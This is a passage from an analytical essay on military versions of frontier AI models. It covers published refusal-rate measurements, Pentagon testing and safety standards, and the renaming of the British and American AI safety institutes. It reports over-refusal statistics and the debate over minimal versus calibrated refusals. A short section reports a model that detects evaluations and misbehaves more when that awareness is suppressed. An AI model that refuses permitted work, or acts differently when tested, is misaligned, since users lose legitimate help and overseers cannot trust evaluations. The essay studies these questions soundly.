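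A government version can change any of these without changing the others. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a term that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. That term does not by itself make the model refuse to analyze such data. A contract can also allow every lawful use while the model still refuses some of them. The Intercept reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, although choosing targets can be legal for an army.

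### The known versions

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security agencies, on June 5, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to supply such custom models. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

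Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This may be a fairly modest change. A public model could reasonably treat a document marked "secret" as a possible leak and decline to read it, which is no use to an analyst with a clearance. If Anthropic changed only that, Claude Gov would refuse less often to read a secret report about a militia, but just as often to plan an attack on it. However, Anthropic also listed "operational support" among the uses, and it did not specify which refusals it had reduced or by how much. It also claimed better command of important languages and dialects, which might prevent more harm in the message summarizer than any refusal would.

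The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a fuller account in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, drawing partly on private sources. He reports that Claude Gov still refused some requests, that separate filters could block a request or flag it for later review, and that Anthropic engineers helped run the system and could monitor its use. Anthropic had also relaxed parts of its usage policy for selected agencies. If he is right, Anthropic adjusted several layers of safeguards but removed none of them.

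OpenAI called its product for GenAI.mil "a custom version of ChatGPT". The publicly described differences mostly concern where it runs and who can see the data. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that the models had safeguards "at the model and platform level" and supported "all lawful uses", but did not explain what happens if a lawful request triggers a safeguard. The features at the August launch, such as file handling and custom chatbots, came from the commercial service, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) noted that Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the GenAI.mil models for combat.

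Google's deal for classified work shows how a government model can differ from the public one without any new training. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the deal gave the Pentagon access to Google's software but involved no custom work or model development, according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, which carried a Reuters summary of a report in The Information that relied on one unnamed person. Both accounts can be true, since Google could loosen the filters around a commercial model without changing the model itself. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept control of its own safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

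Starshield AI supplies the Pentagon with Grok for Government, the version of xAI's chatbot on GenAI.mil. This version's advertised features include "fast" and "expert" modes and reusable "playbooks", according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. These features don't show whether it refuses fewer requests than the public Grok.

| Version | Training | Filters | Policy or contract |
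|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Refuses less with classified material | Customized, according to Mowshowitz | Exceptions for selected agencies |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | "Custom", without details | Present, without details | "All lawful uses" |
| Google's classified service | No custom model, according to Google | Adjustable at the government's request, according to The Information | Any lawful government purpose |
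| Grok for Government | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The disputed clause appears in a version of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement labeled "P00003", which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. It required OpenAI, among other things, to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document did not list the requests that the models should stop refusing.

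OpenAI denied agreeing to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department: "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it".

The government's account changed over several days. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the document might be a draft but could not explain how it had passed through the release process. He promised a full accounting, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but did not say when. A Pentagon spokesman added that the phrase did not appear in any active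 contract with OpenAI.

The best evidence against OpenAI is a separate page, signed by both parties on February 6, that shows the company agreeing to an expanded P00003. But a draft and the final text would normally share a number, so the signatures don't prove which wording OpenAI accepted. The timing of the lawyer's retraction looks bad, but it would look the same if OpenAI had pointed out a genuine mistake. The February 27 version doesn't help, because officials redacted its section on testing these models.

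The signed P00003 would settle the matter, but TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reported in mid-September that OpenAI had not made the complete contract public.

By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon proposed the clause and OpenAI objected. The department therefore wanted a model that rarely refused, whether or not it got one. This counts slightly against the idea that developers led the military toward weaker safeguards.

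Khlaaf told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". Her reading goes further than the clause, because external filters and a strict contract can still constrain a model that seldom refuses. She also objected to private companies deciding what guardrails should constrain a state at war. Her two complaints are consistent only if public authorities set strict limits. The Pentagon was a public authority, but it was asking for fewer limits.

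### How often do models refuse military questions?

Two groups published measurements in 2026, with wildly different results.

The high figures come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). FitzGerald, Bates and their colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and would benefit if buyers decided that public ones refuse too much. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically and commonly ask. They also picked questions that a model was likely to refuse.

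A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't". When it found one, a second AI model judged whether the model being tested had refused, dodged the question or simply lacked the information. Across 31 public models, the refusal rate ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.3%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% and returned a blank for another 12.8%, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters outside the model.

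Refusal rates also depended on the model's settings. A fast version of Grok 4.1 refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first. If the Grok on GenAI.mil behaves similarly, a soldier could change how often it refuses by switching modes.

EdgeRunner's published results also show that military training does not necessarily reduce refusals. The company built one of its models by further training an open OpenAI model for military tasks. The original model refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and the military version refused 96.7%.

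The low figures come from *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Virginia Tech study that the US Office of Naval Research helped fund. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One question is about the limits on an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and attackers must take feasible precautions. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, and most refused none.

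GPT-5 Mini, which both groups tested, refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the legal ones. Test design probably explains most of the gap. EdgeRunner's veterans looked for questions that would provoke refusals, while Johns and colleagues screened theirs for violent wording that might set off a filter. Picking an answer from three options is also a more innocuous task than writing one.

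Estimating how often a soldier would meet a refusal in a normal week would require a random sample of real requests, including routine ones about travel forms, and neither figure comes from such a sample. EdgeRunner's rates are also sensitive to small changes in the questions. When other AI models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' set, all 31 public models refused less often, and the rate for one of them, Command R+, fell from 80.8% to 30.1%. EdgeRunner keeps the veterans' questions private, citing national security, so outsiders can't judge how many of them a model should have answered.

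### Refusal as a mission risk

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military work is inherently violent and that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. A model that treats questions about these subjects as dangerous leaves soldiers without information when they may have little time. Johns and colleagues found refusals rare in their test but worry because they tended to involve consequential matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of the refusals.

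A system safety engineer should accept this argument. If the message summarizer refused 1.7% of 10,000 messages a day, people would have to read those 170 themselves. Most would be about bombs and attacks, which are the messages the unit most needs to see. If the software skipped blank replies without telling anyone, an analyst could miss a warning. A hazard analysis ought to include that failure as well as the summary that drops a "not".

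The argument supports removing *needless* refusals, but EdgeRunner's stated aim is zero refusals. Some requests are unlawful, and a refusal might be the last thing that makes somebody stop and think. A higher answer rate also doesn't mean that the answers are right. Johns and colleagues prefer "calibrated refusals" that separate lawful requests from prohibited ones, with a second program that checks answers against military rules and passes doubtful cases to a person.

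Small changes in wording or settings can switch off a model's refusals, so an engineer would rather rely on a more predictable barrier. A military version that refuses less could therefore be as safe as the public one, or safer, if something dependable replaced the refusals. Someone would have to show what that replacement was, and a safety case is the obvious place to do it.

### Who tests the changed version?

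When developers release a frontier model, they usually publish a system card, a report on their tests and the results. How far the public model's card applies to a government version depends on what the developer changed. If only the contract is different, the results still describe the model, although they may have little to do with its new uses. If the filters are different, any test that included the old filters is out of date. If the developer retrained the model, all the results are in doubt, because training aimed at one behavior can alter others.

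Claude Gov seems to belong in the last group. Anthropic wrote that it "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models" but gave no results in the announcement. This is slightly puzzling, because a model built to refuse less should score differently on at least some refusal tests, and Anthropic did not explain which differences it considered acceptable. The statement partly supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about vocabulary, since "safety testing" that Anthropic applies to all Claude models is unlikely to have been designed around intelligence work.

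Anthropic was more specific when it sued the government in March 2026. It told the court in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That would be useful to a military buyer, but Anthropic disclosed it in a lawsuit rather than in a system card.

The known testing for GenAI.mil concerns security. According to Military Times, a former defense official told Defense One that preparing a model for the platform involves the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, and the National Security Agency. OpenAI's February announcement contains no test results for the custom ChatGPT. The redacted section of OpenAI's contract may be the only description of how the company tests its mission models.

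Outside researchers can't easily check how the government models behave. Anthropic restricts Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments, and both refusal studies tested models available to the public or ordinary business customers. Johns and colleagues concluded that using general-purpose models to support military decisions without further controls is "premature". They want tests based on military rules before any defense use, but they could not check whether the government versions would pass.

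## What testing must a defense system pass, and have frontier models passed it?

The checks a system must pass before the American military can use it depend on whether it is a weapon, how the Defense Department bought it and what the contract requires. On the ordinary route, engineers look for hazards, testers try the system out, and an official accepts whatever risk remains. The Pentagon has also created faster routes that shorten some of these steps or make them optional, and frontier developers have mostly used those.

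### The risk grid

The Pentagon's main safety standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. Engineers who follow it list the ways a system could cause harm, then rate each hazard by severity and probability. A "catastrophic" hazard could kill someone or cause at least $10 million in damage, while a "negligible" one could cause at most a minor injury or less than $100,000 in damage. Each combination has a risk level:

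| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A program manager can accept a low or medium risk. A program executive officer, who oversees several programs, must sign off on a serious risk, and the service's top acquisition official must sign off on a high risk. A representative of the system's users must also agree to serious and high risks.

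One death is enough to make a hazard catastrophic on this grid, whereas OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A safety officer who reads that a model poses no "catastrophic" risk could badly misunderstand what the developer tested. Khlaaf and Myers West worry about this kind of confusion.

In the message summarizer example, one dangerous summary a day got past the analysts. If such a summary can get the wrong man killed, the hazard is catastrophic and frequent, and the top acquisition official would have to sign off on the risk. The standard may not cover this case, though. Its stated purpose is to protect personnel from "accidental death" and equipment from accidental damage, and a strike on a misidentified man is deliberate, even though he was chosen by mistake.

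Khlaaf and Myers West cite MIL-STD-882E as a source of thresholds for acceptable risk, but those thresholds mostly determine who must sign off on a risk, not whether the military may use the system. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so an official can knowingly accept a high risk. The standard binds a contractor only if the contract calls for it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists a September 2023 revision, but the section on mandatory tasks still has the same wording.

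Engineers can rarely estimate a failure rate for software as they can for a brake or a valve. MIL-STD-882E instead bases the required analysis and testing on how much control the software has and how bad a failure would be. Software that acts by itself gets the most scrutiny, and software that only informs a person gets less.

### Developmental and operational testing

The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, distinguishes developmental testing, which checks that a system meets its design requirements, from operational testing, which checks that it serves its purpose in use. A developmental test of the summarizer might use stored messages whose meaning linguists have already established. An operational test would have ordinary analysts use the model on a night shift, with bad recordings and too little time.

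The Department of Defense (2023) requires operational tests of a system's cybersecurity to involve representative users and a representative environment, which may include the help desk and training materials.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the people who develop a weapon would not be the only ones to judge it. A major weapons program must complete operational testing before full production, and the director reports the results to Congress. This checkpoint works better for a tank than for a model that its vendor replaces every few months. The Defense Science Board also thought the old framework was tied too closely to buying decisions, and called for continuous testing. Its advice is a good reason to change the rules but not to cut testing, which the board recommended expanding.

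In December 2024, the Department of Defense's test director approved *DoDM 5000.96*, a manual on operational testing. It applies to software from the normal acquisition system and from "other non-standard acquisition systems", so on paper, a language model that the Pentagon buys as a prototype can still face an operational test.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires weapons that can select or attack targets with little human involvement to go through "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" developmental and operational testing. The department adds in its summary that a weapon must have shown reliability and suitability under realistic conditions. The directive does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

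Some of these weapons also need approval from senior officials, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve each one twice, first before formal development and again before troops receive it. The research chief joins them for the first decision and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

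Outsiders can't tell how often officials have applied these rules. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or that any that did had received waivers. In 2023 an official said that the process had started but that he could not discuss it in an unclassified setting, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

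The defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 now requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, the notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it will last. The notice goes to the committees, so the public may still not learn of a waiver.

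The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapons. The message summarizer is not a weapon, so none of these tests would apply to it, even if its summaries routinely led to air strikes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs a "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. That change would close much of this gap in the testing requirements.

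On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the revision compressed testing or reduced commanders' judgment over the use of force. The yearly reviews could also add tests as models change, but the order to remove barriers makes that less likely.

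### The faster routes

The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for prototypes. Congress has exempted prototype agreements from most procurement law, so the Pentagon can sign them quickly, often with companies unwilling to do the usual paperwork. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can sometimes move to production without a new competition. These exemptions shorten the buying process without shortening the testing. But the parties negotiate most of the terms, so they may have to deliberately add a safety requirement that a conventional contract might include as standard.

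Task Force Lima ran from August 2023 to December 2024, and there is no sign that it waived a test. Khlaaf and Myers West object that it relied on capability evaluations and that its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, offered few details about how it would test anything. This looks more like a missed opportunity than a lowered standard. Some officials were cautious at the time. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

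In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. The tests that Congress requires remained in place, but a smaller office can oversee fewer programs, and it can easily leave out a new kind of software with no history of accidents.

The biggest change on paper was the Department of War's AI strategy (2026). It was one of three memos on AI, data and innovation that the Pentagon issued on January 9, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 are both department documents, so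 the board could presumably waive parts of them, although a statute now requires the notice to Congress.

Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The only other primary criterion in the memo is a benchmark for "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning. He set no limit on how often a model may be wrong in a particular job. The AI office must rank projects by speed and impact, and these include AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

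He said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In a speech three days later, he said barriers such as testing were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The Pentagon applied the same thinking to anti-drone weapons in the fall of 2026. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described the aim as reforming a slow approval process. Under the new rules, officials should reuse earlier test data and may grant temporary approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, according to a Pentagon release carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who refuse permission must document the reason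 and send it to a central task force, but the release doesn't mention a matching duty for those who grant it.

The services will also stop repeating a safety review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. That rule is sensible for a gun, but for a system like the one OpenAI and Anduril planned, somebody must decide whether a new version of the model is a material change. Monthly updates could require monthly reviews if each new version counts as one. Otherwise, an old review could cover a model that the reviewers never saw.

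| Route or change | Waived | Shortened | Still applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreements | Most procurement law | Contracting | Operational testing rules for software |
| Task Force Lima and its successor | Nothing known | The step from study to experiment | Existing rules, with few details of new ones |
| Cuts to the test office, 2025 | No statutory test | Staff and contractor support | Operational tests for major programs |
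| AI strategy, January 2026 | Any non-statutory rule, if the board agrees | Time from public release to military use | Statutes, and rules that the board leaves alone |
| Anti-drone memo, 2026 | Repeat safety reviews without a material change | Legal reviews, generally to 10 days | Initial safety and legal reviews |

The Pentagon added some rules in the same period. In February 2026 Emil Michael, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board's parent office, approved the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual for testing systems against cyberattack. New software rules took effect on September 8, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-written change that affects safety. The software rules would not cover an intelligence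 summary from the same model, though a faulty summary could do as much damage as a bad line of code.

### How many trials does a threshold demand?

Safety integrity levels show what a numerical threshold would involve. The failure rates below come from Khlaaf and Myers West. The last column gives the number of independent trials a system would have to complete without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the least strict failure rate at each level.

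| Level | Failures when needed | Reduction in risk | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 29,956 |

A system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without failing. Testers want that chance to be 5% or less, so that a system with that failure rate would probably fail at least once during testing. If p is 1%, 300 trials are enough, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a rate of 0.01% requires about 30,000 trials.

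Suppose an official decides that the summarizer may point to the wrong person at most once in 10,000 messages. Linguists would have to check about 30,000 summaries against the original messages and find no such mistake. At five minutes each, this would take 2,500 hours. To finish within Hegseth's 30 days (about 22 working days), the unit would need 15 linguists doing nothing else, and again for the next model. If they found one mistake, they would have to check about 47,000 summaries in total. Since the unit handles 10,000 messages a day, a model that barely met the limit would still point to the wrong person about once a day.

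Engineers normally check ordinary software by reading its code as well as running trials. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper from another Washington think tank, explains why reading the code works badly for language models, whose behavior comes from up to trillions of learned numbers instead of written rules. More of the evidence that a model is fit for use therefore has to come from trials, though probably not all of it. Independent barriers and limits on use can reduce how much anyone needs to trust the model.

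A benchmark score can't replace these trials. The questions would have to be a fair sample of the unit's own messages, with its dialects and recording quality, and nobody builds a public benchmark that way. Most benchmarks are also too small. A perfect score on the 519 legal and ethical questions that Johns and colleagues used would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, and only for multiple-choice questions of that kind. Developers may also have trained a model on the questions or on very similar ones. And if 50 questions depend on the same idiom, a model that misinterprets it will fail all of them, so they give testers much less information than 50 unrelated questions would.

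Some models also detect that they are being tested. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it suspected a test over 80% of the time in some evaluations of misbehavior, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, it misbehaved more. Test awareness probably matters little for errors such as a misheard word, but it makes a good test result weaker evidence that a model won't deliberately hide information.

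Real use could supply trials much more cheaply, but only if someone establishes the right answer each time. Hegseth did ask for feedback from operators "within days not years". In her letter to him, Warren noted the Pentagon's report that more than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts. Without a check on the answers, those figures show only how widely staff use the systems.

### Office work, human checks and the cost of delay

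Defenders of the fast routes can reply that most of this is irrelevant to what people do with GenAI.mil. If a model garbles a summary of the travel regulations, someone has to redo a form. On the MIL-STD-882E grid, a negligible hazard is at most a medium risk even if it happens constantly, and a program manager can accept it. Requiring 30,000 trials before a clerk can use a model to draft an email would be absurd. A safety standard should not treat every use of a model alike, and Khlaaf and Myers West's own insistence on context supports lighter testing for these uses.

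A human check can also reduce the testing that a more dangerous use requires. If a model errs once in 1,000 messages and analysts catch nine out of ten bad summaries, the unit's overall error rate is one in 10,000. Testers would then need only about 3,000 successful trials of the model. They would also have to test the analysts, for instance by planting false summaries and counting how many they missed. An analyst who sees only a fluent English summary cannot tell that the model dropped a "not", so to catch nine out of ten errors, analysts would have to read the originals, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

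Delay also carries risks. A drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024, and troops lack a defensive system for every year developers spend perfecting it. Michael made the general case for speed in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Safety engineers routinely accept such trade-offs, but they compare the risks of a particular system with the risks of doing without it. Hegseth announced a single conclusion for all military AI, whether it handles travel forms or kill chains.

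The reply is weakest for uses that feed targeting. An error there could kill someone, the analyst may be in a hurry, and by several accounts the military has used frontier models inside Maven, which it uses to find targets. CNAS accepts the need for urgency but still concludes that many national-security uses have "little to no tolerance for unreliability". It also cites a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software that led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in 1991. The Patriot was a conventional system that had gone through traditional testing, so such testing does not guarantee reliability either, but engineers could read the Patriot's code afterward to find the fault.

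### Did the standard of proof fall?

The written testing standard for military AI in general fell in January 2026, when Hegseth allowed a board to waive testing and made speed a condition of purchase. He had already halved the staff of the office that checks test results. Rathbun's advice against operational use and Hegseth's 30-day deadline are less than three years apart and reflect clearly different standards.

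The strictest tests never covered software that only informs a targeting decision. Directive 3000.09 excluded it before any frontier developer had a Pentagon contract. General rules on safety and operational testing could have applied, but whether MIL-STD-882E applies depends on the contract, and the government has redacted the testing section of OpenAI's contract. Here, the better criticism is that the Pentagon allowed models into work that the strictest tests already left out.

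It is unknown whether any frontier model has passed an operational test for such a use. In July 2026 Warren complained that the Pentagon had not given Congress or the public "any meaningful details" about its testing and safeguards. The Pentagon may have run such tests in secret. But it has publicized user numbers, security approvals and launch dates for these systems, and it could easily have added a good accuracy result if it had one.

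The January memo is also the best public evidence so far on whether talk of catastrophe helped lower the standard (claim 5). Hegseth justified the change by citing the race with America's adversaries and did not mention any developer's warning. But he described the risk he was willing to accept with the AI safety field's term "alignment", rather than naming a concrete harm such as shooting the wrong people. Khlaaf and Myers West saw something similar in Vance's speech, where a vague idea of safety was easy to dismiss. The memo does not support their other suggestion, that developers' safety claims mislead officials into approving systems.

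## What changed when the British and American AI safety institutes were renamed?

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test frontier models and study their risks. Both are civilian bodies, separate from the military's testers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. That June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

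Khlaaf and Myers West published their paper between the two renaming announcements. They argued that AI researchers had tied "safety" to speculative harm, which let politicians dismiss the word along with its engineering meaning. The two governments mostly dropped bias and kept weapons and cyberattacks, but if this argument explains the new names, they should have dropped the more speculative risks first.

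### Britain's institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, at any scale from one person to the whole world. That would include a message summarizer putting the wrong man on a target list. The planned tests were narrower. They covered abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society such as bias and discrimination, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. None of these tests would show whether a model was reliable enough for a particular job.

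Ministers acknowledged this limit, writing that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one. This weakens Khlaaf and Myers West's comparison of the institute with the Pentagon's Task Force Lima. Both relied on capability evaluations, but the institute had already declined to make the kind of claim that such evaluations can't support.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would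 "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its original plan had included bias but not freedom of speech, so only the exclusion of bias removed planned work.

Kyle also claimed that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programs, and that its separate work on AI assurance would help the economy adopt AI safely. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", and not only from people misusing them, which the press release had left out. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* had therefore overstated the change when it reported that the institute would stop looking at "the risks of AI" altogether.

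The new name changed the meaning of the technical term "AI security". In 2023 the government had defined it as protecting AI systems from attack. By 2025 the government used "security" to mean protecting the country from people who misuse those systems. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly add this to their list of revised terms, although in this case a government made the revision.

The announcement mentioned no change in staff or budget apart from the crime team. In 2023 ministers had promised to fund the institute at its 2024–25 level every year until 2030, provided it still needed the money. It has continued to publish test results as the AI Security Institute, including 2026 results on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that includes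 neither "safety" nor "security".

### America's institute

The American institute had studied the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was much harsher about the previous approach than Kyle had been. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but their systems would still have to meet "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" and read the change as a move from safety to secure innovation.

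CAISI's list of tasks is less radical than Lutnick's remarks. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described these tasks as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

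One of CAISI's new tasks is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This fits poorly with its other tasks, because an office that tests American models for danger and also argues abroad against regulating them has a reason to prefer reassuring results.

| Subject | British institute, 2023 | British institute, 2025 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
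| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Moved to other programs | Not listed |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed by name | Yes, with a new team | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, according to Kyle's letter | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not singled out | Yes, "wherever they come from" | Yes, especially adversaries' |
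| Foreign regulation | No | No | Yes, to oppose it |

### What did Vance dismiss?

Vice President Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, three days before the British announcement. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he opened by contrasting his subject, AI opportunity, with the safety theme of an earlier summit. He promised to keep American AI "free from ideological bias" and attacked European rules on online content and privacy. He said that preventing a predator from reaching a child online was very different from stopping an adult from reading what a government considers misinformation.

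Khlaaf and Myers West concentrate on Vance's remark about "hand-wringing". But Vance also said that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025), so he was not rejecting every meaning of "safety".

His examples also suggest a different reason for his hostility. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) offers the explanation that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. On this account, "safety" became a political target because people associated it with bias and misinformation, which are present-day harms and much closer to what the AI Now Institute studies than human extinction is.

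The topics the two governments dropped fit Kraus's explanation better than Khlaaf and Myers West's. Britain moved work on bias elsewhere and kept loss of control, the most speculative risk on its list. The American evidence is more mixed. Lutnick's department did not mention loss of control, and it limited CAISI's national-security tests to "demonstrable" risks, a word that suggests impatience with hypothetical dangers.

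There is even less evidence that the renamings displaced the engineering sense of "safety". The British institute had never certified that a system was fit for a particular use, and the department kept its separate work on assurance. To show that the engineering sense was lost, Khlaaf and Myers West would need to identify an engineering requirement that officials weakened because they no longer took the word "safety" seriously.

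Vance also shared some of their suspicion of the industry. In a clip of the speech on Dailymotion, he says that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is some evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe gave developers standing with the government (claim 2). The vice president was treating developers' requests for safety rules as possibly self-serving five months before the Pentagon signed its agreements with four of them.

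### Who wanted the change?

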